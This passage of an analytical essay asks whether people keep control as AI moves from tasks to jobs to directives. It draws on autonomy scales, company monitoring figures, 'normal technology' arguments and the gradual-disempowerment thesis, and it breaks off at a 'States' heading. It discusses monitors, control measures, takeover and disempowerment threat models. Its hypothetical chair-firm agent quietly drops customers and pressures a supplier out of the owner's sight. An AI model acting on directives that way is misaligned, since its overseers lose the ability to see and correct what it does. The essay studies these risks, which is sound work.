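# Whether people keep control over what AI is told to do as it takes on tasks, jobs and high-level directives

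## From homework to jobs to directives: what is handed over at each stage

A person types what they want into an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and it returns an essay, a translation or program code. In the first years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, most requests were small. A student, for example, asked for help with homework, read the answer and handed it in. Developers have since built AI agents, programs that work through many steps on their own and can use a web browser, a code editor or a company's files. Firms now give agents parts of jobs, and some people have begun to give them broad goals without specifying the rest.

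People who study AI disagree about what will happen to human control as AI takes on more work. Some expect people to keep setting the goals while machines do the work. Others expect human influence to fade without anyone seizing it, or to end up with a small group who command the machines. Still others think the outcome depends mainly on whether AI systems follow instructions. All these views concern delegation, which means handing a task or decision to someone or something else while keeping the right to take it back. How much control a person gives up by delegating depends on what the instruction leaves undecided.

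### What the person still supplies

In a task, the person says what the output should be and can check it. The homework essay is a task because the teacher set the question, the student knows roughly what a good answer looks like, and either can read the essay in ten minutes.

In a job, the AI works over days or weeks and chooses the sub-tasks itself. The person still says what the job is for and what counts as doing it well, but nobody writes out the steps beforehand or reads everything the AI produces along the way.

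A directive is an instruction that states a goal and leaves the means to whoever carries it out. An AI given the directive "Make this firm profitable" has to choose the means and the intermediate goals. It also has to decide how profitable the firm should be, by when, and who may be made worse off and by how much, because the directive doesn't set these standards.

People give up this much control for practical reasons. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton point out that driverless taxis would be useless if the rider had to specify every action between the kerb and the destination. The rider sets the goal and some constraints, and the vehicle works out the rest, including split-second choices that leave no time to ask anyone. Chai and Railton also say plainly that this reduces human control and oversight.

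In a hypothetical eighty-person firm that makes office chairs, the sales manager first asks an AI system for a letter to a customer who pays late. She reads it, changes a line and sends it. A year later, the firm gives an agent the whole job of collecting overdue invoices. The agent decides whom to chase first, how firmly to write and when to offer a payment plan, while the manager checks a sample of letters and the monthly total. Then the owner, tired of losses, tells an agent to make the firm profitable. The agent finds that school orders lose money and drops them, switches to a cheaper steel supplier, and decides that three weeks is an acceptable delivery time, while the owner sees only the accounts.

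In a further possible step, the AI proposes the directives that it will carry out. The agent reports that chairs will never earn much and sets out three other directions the firm could take, with forecasts and a recommendation, and the owner picks one.

| Decision in the chair firm | Task | Job | Directive | AI proposes the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm should aim at | Owner | Owner | Owner, in one sentence | AI drafts the options, owner picks |
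| Intermediate goals, such as which products to drop | Owner and managers | Owner and managers | AI | AI |
| What counts as good enough | Manager | Manager | AI | AI |
| Which steps to take, in which order | Manager | AI | AI | AI |
| How a person checks the result | Reads the letter | Looks at samples and monthly totals | Looks at the profit | Compares the profit with the AI's own forecast |

The bottom row changes as much as the others. A manager can tell whether a letter is fine before it is sent. Profit arrives a year later and depends on steel prices and interest rates as well as on the agent. The profit figure also doesn't show how the agent earned it, so an owner who would have objected to how the agent treated a supplier may never find out.

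The owner has the same legal position in every column, and she can dismiss the agent at any time. She keeps all the formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and in the last two columns she has lost a good deal of it without anyone amending a contract or taking a vote.

The stages describe delegation but don't dictate how it must develop. The chair firm can hand over its invoices and permanently leave decisions about its product range to people, or it can take the invoices back after a bad month. Directives are also much older than AI, since any owner who hires a managing director issues one. The boundaries between stages are blurry too. Collecting invoices looks like a job to the owner, but it looks like a directive to anyone who has had to decide when to give a struggling customer more time to pay.

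### How often the agent comes back to the person

A person can give an AI an open-ended instruction and still be involved at every step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They sort agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the user's role can vary independently, they keep the model, its tools and the request the same in each case. The user always wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

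A user acting as an operator does the planning. She decides to read reports first and look at data later, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when she asks. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it, keeping the data analysis for herself and giving the reading to the agent. She can take over its part at any moment. When she acts as a consultant, the agent leads. It plans and carries out the work over a long stretch, asking for her expertise and preferences. She can comment, pause it or request changes, but she may be unable to take over the work.

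An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her approval. It shows her its plan only for information. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates how this differs from the consultant role with the example of a final report. A consultant's agent would ask what she wants from the report, whereas an approver's agent has already picked a format and asks her to confirm it. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

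Feng and colleagues conclude from this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended if the work is simple. Their example of a weak but highly autonomous agent has a calculator as its only tool and processes figures in the background all day.

The claim seems right as far as it goes, and it counters the common inference that people must decide less because AI can do more. But the developer mostly chooses the level, so a user who would like to be consulted may find no product that offers this. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an agent's level also depends on capability. An evaluator would run the agent without help, add human involvement step by step until the agent passes some threshold, and assign the level at which it first succeeds.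 By that procedure, an agent that can do everything alone counts as fully autonomous, whatever its designers intended. Designers still have a choice once the agent no longer needs help, but that choice becomes harder to see and probably harder to defend commercially.

The paper defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent that hires a second agent is the second agent's user. A chain of such requests could therefore have an attentive approver at every step but a person only at the top.

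### Where things stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of how large a task an AI system can take on is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, commonly 50% or 80%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, a model from March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in the spring of 2026, the figure was "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites this figure along with METR's remark that it was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons have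 lately grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Its author expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

The 16-hour figure measures how long the work takes a person, not how long the model ran, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR regards values beyond 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of more than a hundred tasks, all of which involve software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also objects to the kind of task, because adjusting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. The limitation is greater for the question of who decides, because METR supplies the goal and pass mark for each task. Time horizons can therefore track the move from tasks to jobs, but they provide almost no information about directives.

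Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure its own delegation more directly with an index, published in September 2026, of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and runs from 0 to 5. At level 2 the AI assists, while a human drives and reviews everything. At level 3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and the human makes the decisions. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5 the AI does the work from end to end with little or no human involvement.

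According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. At level 5, as Anthropic describes it, the AI identifies the problem itself, determines what needs doing, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it. Level 5 therefore includes some of what the chair firm's agent did when it proposed a new line of business, while level 4 looks more like a job.

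Claude also helped rate the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including workplace messages on Slack, and grouped them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, 378 of them in the finest category. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each one, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective, and subjectivity would matter most at the border between levels 3 and 4. More than 64% of the work is rated exactly level 3 (over 90% minus 26%), so a slightly more generous reading of "high-level request" could move much of it to level 4. The trend is believable, since OpenAI reports something similar from its own records, but the 26% figure is less reliable than its precision suggests.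 Outsiders may soon be able to check it, as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees.

What human supervision means in practice depends on how many agents there are. Mint reports that about 30,000 are at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the month's more than a billion decisions. A second automated system checks finished work and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures describe monitoring for dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic's researchers presumably read the results of their own agents' work too,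 but another program is still the first to read most of what the agents do.

In the same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern". This is a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Because the ratio measures running time, it doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

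OpenAI says, "People still set our research priorities," and adds that people also judge which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Two of its measurements support this. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which puts much of this work closer to Feng's collaborator or consultant than to the observer. And when OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by research phase, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The intervention figure is the stronger evidence, because planning takes few words whether a person or an agent does it. An agent could have a large influence with little text, since a recommendation to abandon one line of research for another fits in a paragraph and may matter more than a month of code.

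There are early signs of AI moving towards choosing the direction of work. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June essay, Anthropic tested models on picking the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. A next step is still a choice of means, and according to the same summary, people for now still judge which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic expects AI to go further. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* lists three futures sketched by the company: the trend stalls, efficiency gains continue while humans keep control of the direction, or AI systems go on to improve themselves in full. Anthropic placed itself on the second path. Willison (2026), in a weblog entry from November, reproduces a passage, apparently also Anthropic's,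 that looks forward to Claude discovering "compute multipliers entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is a technique that gets more out of the same hardware, so even then people would set the goal and hand over the search for ways to meet it.

Chai and Railton observe that people at present set most AI systems' goals from outside, as a passenger names a destination, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and plans. But Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this limit. Humans and other animals also revise their end goals, and doing so makes them more flexible.

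Almost all of this evidence comes from software and from two companies that build AI. Other fields are at different stages. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that use of Claude was concentrated in coding, where a failed test quickly shows that something went wrong. A driverless taxi follows a small directive on every trip, while a hospital may let an AI system only propose a diagnosis. The chair firm could plausibly have agents at the job stage in its accounts office and none on the factory floor. AI has therefore reached the stage of directives in some kinds of work but not in most.

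### What losing a say would mean

If the directives do spread, it isn't obvious what people would have lost, since many might be better off. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) draws a useful distinction between two senses of power. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do something is a capacity to act, and Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worth doing.

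If one party acquires illegitimate power over another, the other party loses by definition, and Bales calls this domination. The word "illegitimate" matters because a basketball coach has power over the team, with its consent and for its benefit, and nobody would call the players disempowered. But one person can gain power to act without anybody losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the patients can do more than before as well. So an argument from "AI systems can do a great deal" to "people can do less" needs a further step, for instance that the AI takes resources people were using, or uses its abilities to gain power over them.

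Bales adds a third notion, disenfranchisement, which is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by losing a say, and it can happen even as people's power to act grows. Ten years on, the owner of the chair firm might have triple the income and time for her grandchildren, while the agents no longer ask her about anything she is able to judge. She would have more power to live as she likes but would have lost her influence over the firm. Across a whole country, the same pattern would give citizens good health and comfortable incomes but no part in deciding what their country does next. Evidence that AI makes people richer or healthier therefore doesn't show that they have kept their say, though it may give them a reason to accept losing it.

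Bales wrote mainly about AI systems that actively seize power, though he also mentions that AI could make the world so complicated that people can no longer understand or shape it. His definition of disenfranchisement covers both. Under it, humanity is not disenfranchised even if a single dictator directs every AI system on earth, because a human still shapes events. That is a sensible place to draw the line for a theory of AI takeover, but it counts too many outcomes as safe when the question is whether people keep control.

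Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether any human decides, whether only a few do, and whether most people have influence. In the chair firm with an obedient agent, one human decides alone, and the eighty employees may have less influence than they had when she needed their agreement to get anything done. People can also have influence without deciding. Most citizens never draft a law, but they matter to those who do because they vote, buy and work, and can refuse to.

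Almost all the evidence from 2026 is about whether any human decides. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, but those people are its own staff. OpenAI opens the same post by stating its belief that advanced AI must be democratically governed, yet none of the post's measurements cover the public's influence on what the company does. Anthropic's outside evaluators, once they arrive, will be able to see more of what happens inside the company, but that access does not give them a vote on it.

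## The view that people will go on directing AI

OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities covers only one company at one moment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people and organisations in general to keep most of the control, even when AI is much more advanced than it is now. They think this requires neither a technical breakthrough nor drastic policy. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people take it up, and that people can and should stay in charge of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. Their claim is partly a forecast and partly advice, and the advice could be good even if nobody follows it and the forecast fails as a result.

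### Why they expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Methods, such as new language models, can improve very fast. Applications take longer, because someone has to turn the method into a product that works in a particular setting. Adoption is slower still and may require firms, professional habits and laws to change.

They compare AI to electrification. Factory owners gained little when they first brought in electric power. The large gains came nearly forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

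Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, shows the danger of moving faster. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about.

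This delay matters for control as well as for the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain from a more capable model to an effect on society, with many points where firms, institutions and policymakers can intervene. The chair firm could buy an agent in an afternoon, but people there would still have to decide which records the agent may see and who answers for its mistakes, unless they handed those decisions over.

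### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think control over AI depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Many arguments that people will lose control begin with superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human intelligence by as much as humans exceed other animals. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that comparison because they don't think anyone can measure intelligence across species on a single scale. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare the power of AI acting alone with that of people using AI.

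In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that a human partner in chess can do little more than defer to the machine, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the whole system. In other tasks, chance limits how well any person or AI can do. As a test of their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

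Narayanan and Kapoor differ from people who fear superintelligence mainly in where they would intervene. Both sides accept that AI capabilities will keep growing. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the systems' power and rely much less on what the systems are disposed to do.

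They think having a person approve every action would lose most of the benefit of automation, and they expect the person to start approving actions without checking them or the firm to lose to a less careful rival. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. Auditors examine a system before and during its use. Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves in ways the operator didn't expect. Under the rule of "least privilege", an agent gets access only to what its task needs. Circuit breakers stop it at preset limits, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. The chair firm's invoice agent might be allowed to write letters and offer payment plans but not to move money, and it might halt whenever the debts it forgave in a week passed a fixed sum.

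The list is sensible, and parts of it are already in use, as in Anthropic's automated monitor. But the essay's main support for it is that such methods worked on earlier software and machines, which didn't look for their own means to a goal. The guide's later claim that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" goes well beyond that support.

If this view is right, human work moves towards specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan uses software as an example. Engineers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. He estimates that writing and debugging made up perhaps a third of the job. AI shrinks that part, while deciding and delivering may grow. He compares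 the engineer to a crane operator, who lifts nothing but remains in control of the crane.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this kind of comparison. When machines replaced physical labor, people turned to mental work, and it is unclear what they will turn to when machines do much of that too. The crane comparison is reassuring because a crane has no views about where the load should go, but an AI agent given a directive has to form something like a view.

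Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but they expect errors to hold firms back, because badly controlled AI would fail too often to make business sense. This is probably the weakest part of their argument. A firm that supervises its agents because they are unreliable has less reason to do so once they improve, and Narayanan himself hopes they will. Commercial pressure would then favor less supervision, and people would keep control only where the law required it or they insisted on it.

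### Why someone has to say what is wanted

A different argument is that AI cannot supply the goals at all. Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that a running computer program just follows its rules, and that nothing in those rules determines what is worth doing. Goals have to come from "outside the system", and humans get theirs from a long biological and cultural history that a purely digital AI hasn't lived through.

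Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argues that people can't just state their goals once, automate everything and stop. His reason is what he calls computational irreducibility: for many systems, even ones with simple rules, the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step. He thinks societies are like this, so events will keep arising that existing automation doesn't cover, as computer security problems did once networks had connected everyone. Each time, there are more possible ways forward than any computer could explore and no theory to determine which is right, so somebody has to choose.

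Wolfram seems right that calculation alone can't determine what the chair firm is for. But his argument doesn't establish how much direction the owner has to supply, or how often. She supplied one sentence, and the agent worked out the rest. The "outside" source also doesn't have to be a person who is deciding now. Wolfram explains that ChatGPT is useful because its developers trained it on billions of pages of human writing. Such a system can use that writing to give a plausible account of what people want. When the chair firm's agent proposes three new directions, the values behind them come from humans, though perhaps not from the owner.

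Wolfram's argument leaves a permanent place for human choice, but it does not show that machines will carry out what people choose. He expects a "civilization of AIs" one day, with its own history and with activities that people could no longer describe in terms of recognisable goals. Irreducibility also counts against human control, because if nobody can predict what a complex system will do without running it, nobody can guarantee that an AI will never do something bad.

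### Owners and boards

Company owners often direct work they couldn't do themselves. An airline's shareholders can't service a jet engine, and neither can most of its directors. But the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve large investments and dismiss managers who do badly. By analogy, people could direct AI systems that are better than they are at nearly everything.

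The analogy with company boards shows that people can direct experts who know more than they do. But boards also depend on outside checks and incentives. Outside auditors check the accounts, managers have salaries and reputations to lose, and courts can punish fraud. If directors distrust what the chief engineer tells them, they can hire another engineer to check it.

Many of those checks work because the manager is a person and other people understand the work. An AI agent has no pension to protect, and if no human can follow its reasoning, the second opinion has to come from another AI, possibly a copy of the same model. The owner of the chair firm would need substitutes for these checks before she was in a position like that of a functioning board. Otherwise she would be more like an owner who reads only the annual profit figure, and human managers have stolen from many such owners.

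Ownership also narrows the group of people who direct anything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp of experts that expects AI to replace much human work without overturning civilisation. Even those in this camp who foresee near-complete automation expect people to go on taking part in the economy, if "only as capital holders and consumers". People with shares, including inherited ones, could then still give directives, while those without shares would have influence only through what they buy and, in a democracy, how they vote.

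Narayanan wouldn't accept this as people staying in control. He calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", however well aligned the AI is, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He wants people to operate AI directly, as a crane operator does, whereas the owners' analogy would have them oversee it from the boardroom. People who expect humans to go on directing AI need to say which kind of control they mean.

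### How the assumptions are holding up

The strongest version of the case depends on slow adoption, people's ability to judge what AI produces, and laws that hold those who deploy AI responsible for the harm it does. Developments since the original essay appeared in April 2025 have challenged all three.

Narayanan's keynote gives the fullest answer to the speed of recent progress. He maintains that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that build their own successors. He argues that rapid improvement in models doesn't undermine the framework, because it never assumed that models would improve slowly. His evidence is the gap between accuracy and reliability. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a firm could safely assign it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which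 would make it close to useless for unattended work. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. When his team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

Hospitals fit Narayanan's account so far. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. The account seems to fit AI companies less well, given the steep rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research. Narayanan can fairly reply that one eager firm doesn't represent the whole economy, and that software hasn't yet begun the kind of deep reorganisation that took decades with electricity. But AI companies build the systems that everyone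 else will use, so how quickly they delegate work to AI matters more than their size suggests.

Narayanan denies that self-improving AI would automatically lead to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. A new medicine, for example, may still need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials, however capable its designer is. He also doubts that AI research is ready for full automation. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own essays, includes an August 2026 investigation whose title states that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The investigation rests on two case studies, so it shows where some agents fell short but gives little evidence of how long that will last.

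Critics object that slow adoption is irrelevant to the gravest risks. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asks whether AI is normal at all. According to Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he accepts their account of the labour market but not their confidence about safety. Their reply concedes part of the objection, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They propose resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would target, for example by finding flaws in hospital software before attackers do and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful models, because openly available models trail the best ones by only months.

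oliviahelens (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, finds significant flaws in the original essay and thinks it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The same critic considers better governance and technical work on alignment extremely urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion might seem a good way to test who is right, but it is hard to falsify. It covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so an AI that changes opinions or raises money for charity doesn't refute it. For the same reason it offers little comfort to anyone supervising an agent. A manager who approves a bad plan usually does so because she thinks it is good for her firm.

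The view also assumes that people can judge results. Narayanan expects AI to take over tasks with checkable answers while people move into evaluation, a shift from rowing the boat to steering the ship. But he warns that automating peer review would give AI systems control over the direction of science. He calls it a trap to give an agent a prompt and accept whatever comes back, and thinks the habit would lead people to give up control gradually. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working with AI, and most people won't. Anthropic's layers of automated review may work well as monitoring, but the people at the end of them judge only what a program has selected. This assumption looks like the weakest of the three, and it is the one that the comparisons to a crane, a ship and a boardroom all rely on.

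The law works best where harm is easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor point to driverless cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and headed for closure. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused and regulators have been slow. Broad directives may well produce harm that is similarly hard to trace, such as when an agent pressures a supplier or quietly drops the customers who cost most to serve. The essay also excludes military AI, though governments have strong reasons to give directives there.

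By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were pessimistic about the United States government, which they say is hampered by veto points and procedures built up over decades. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where they and their opponents agree. Their case depends on legal responsibility, which is therefore firmest in fields such as aviation that had strict safety rules long before people gave directives to AI.

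## The view that human influence drains away without any seizure of power

Narayanan and Kapoor find slow change reassuring because it gives firms and governments time to keep people in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control through slow change too. In their account, nobody seizes power and no AI system has to disobey. Firms, officials and private individuals replace people with AI, one role at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better. After enough replacements, people have little remaining influence over the economy, culture or the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual disempowerment could be permanent.

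The paper, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, rests on the idea that institutions serve people largely because they need people.

### Why a customer can buy coffee

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how an economy can give people what they want without anyone directing it to. Almost anyone in a rich country can reliably buy one. Farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all help to produce it, mostly for their own benefit and without planning to supply any particular customer. Customers can pay mainly because they do work that somebody else needs.

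On this view, an institution is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. (Researchers use the same word for an AI system that does what its users or developers intend.) People keep institutions aligned explicitly when they steer them on purpose, as when customers boycott a coffee chain, baristas go on strike, or voters elect a government that raises the minimum wage. Alignment is implicit when an institution serves people because it depends on their work and thought. The coffee chain needs its customers' money, whether or not its managers care about them, and the customers' employers need their work.

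Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an economy without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the output of the United States, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60% there for over a century. So people still supply most of the work and most of the demand. It is harder to show that the economy serves people because it depends on them, since no country has had one without the other. Retired people consume without working, but they pay with past earnings or other people's taxes, so they are not a counterexample.

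### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues divide their argument into six claims, some about the world today and some about how AI will change it.

| Claim | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this | Empirical | Everyday experience, with terrible exceptions in history |
| 2. They do so because people steer them and because they rely on human work and thought | Empirical | History of work, taxes and armies; no case without human work to compare |
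| 3. If they rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken and outcomes may drift from what people want | Conditional prediction | Reasoning from claim 2 |
| 4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively | Empirical premise, then prediction | Known harms of markets; the part about AI is extrapolation |
| 5. They affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse | Empirical premise, then prediction | Cases of lobbying, propaganda and advertising |
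| 6. If misalignment grows in all of them, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps to survive | Prediction | Reasoning from the other five |

None of these claims is a prediction that AI will replace people. The third is conditional, and Kulveit and colleagues defend its condition separately. Like critics of the crane comparison, they doubt that people will always have more complex work to move into. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do, but AI may eventually handle both that decision and the arithmetic. Narayanan expects people to move into deciding and evaluating, so he could accept the first two claims but dispute the third claim's condition.

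In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of the paper but thinks the first claim overstates how well existing institutions serve people. He writes that they often do a terrible job of satisfying people and get away with it because modern societies produce so much more than they need. If so, institutions could become much worse before anyone's survival was at stake.

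### The economy

Suppose a rival of the chair firm lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices, and gets better results than people could. The chair firm's owner can keep checking every decision, but she will be slower and her chairs will cost more. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms in her position to hand over authority as well as tasks, or to lose out to firms that do. AI labour is also much easier to expand. An experienced buyer takes years to train and can work only so many hours, whereas a firm can copy a capable agent for the price of the computing power and run it all night.

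The law widens the gap, because an employer who hires a clerk has to follow rules on wages and safety and pay social contributions, and the clerk pays income tax. A firm that uses an AI agent instead avoids the costs of employment, but laws on liability and data protection still apply to it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that AI systems operate in a regulatory vacuum by comparison.

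Expectations can speed up replacement as well. If students think AI will take over bookkeeping, fewer will study to be bookkeepers, and firms will spend less on training. A few years later the chair firm may need an AI bookkeeper because it can't find a good human one, even if the AI has turned out worse than the students expected.

People also lose influence as customers. Workers whom employers no longer need have less to spend, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, and AI recommendations may increasingly influence what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

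Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning AI would be enough for its owners to keep the influence that workers lose. AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for owners to oversee, which would leave them with little more than formal authority. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves. They also cite an argument by Millidge about England's landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that rapid growth can ruin particular owners, but since the entrepreneurs were also people, it gives little reason to think that owners in general could lose power to their own property.

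Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from the worse case of absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. They apply this distinction to all three systems.

Relative disempowerment in the economy could look like a boom. Workers' share of income would fall towards zero while people lived on dividends or state payments, and a growing part of output would go to projects that serve no human purpose, such as vast computing centres used for problems no human understands. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food would become expensive even though entertainment cost almost nothing, and firms would stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

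### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues understand culture broadly, as beliefs and habits as well as art, and treat it as something that evolves. Recipes, songs and ways of settling disputes spread when people copy them. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all of them have needed human hosts. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage any belief could do.

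AI could remove that limit by taking over what the hosts do. It already makes songs, pictures and essays, selects among them when it recommends or summarises, and consumes them when it reads what people and other AI systems have posted. Writers may start writing for AI readers, as many already do for recommendation algorithms.

People have reasons to welcome each step. An AI companion offers patience and affection that many people can't easily get from other humans. Once friends and colleagues get their news and entertainment through AI, staying out puts a person at a disadvantage. People also need time to learn what to be wary of, as they did with spam and social media, and AI may change culture faster than they can learn. For example, it could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in the time a human author needs to write one.

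The paper's most concrete example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and developers trained later models on data that included those texts. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models such as Llama 3.1. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But people still did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, and companies have since modified their products to suppress it.

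Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish but be marginal beside a much larger culture produced by AI. Under absolute disempowerment, people neither understand most culture nor benefit from it. AI systems could sustain an ideology that is disastrous for humans, and some people might serve only as a resource in conflicts between such ideologies.

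Culture shapes what people want, so it is hard to tell when it has drifted away from what they want. If AI companions change people's idea of friendship and people like the result, their preferences may simply have changed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and reply that one can still compare how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That comparison can show that extremes such as a destructive cult are harmful, but it doesn't settle whether most of the changes they describe would leave people worse off. Their case that culture would become misaligned is therefore weaker than their case about the economy.

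### States

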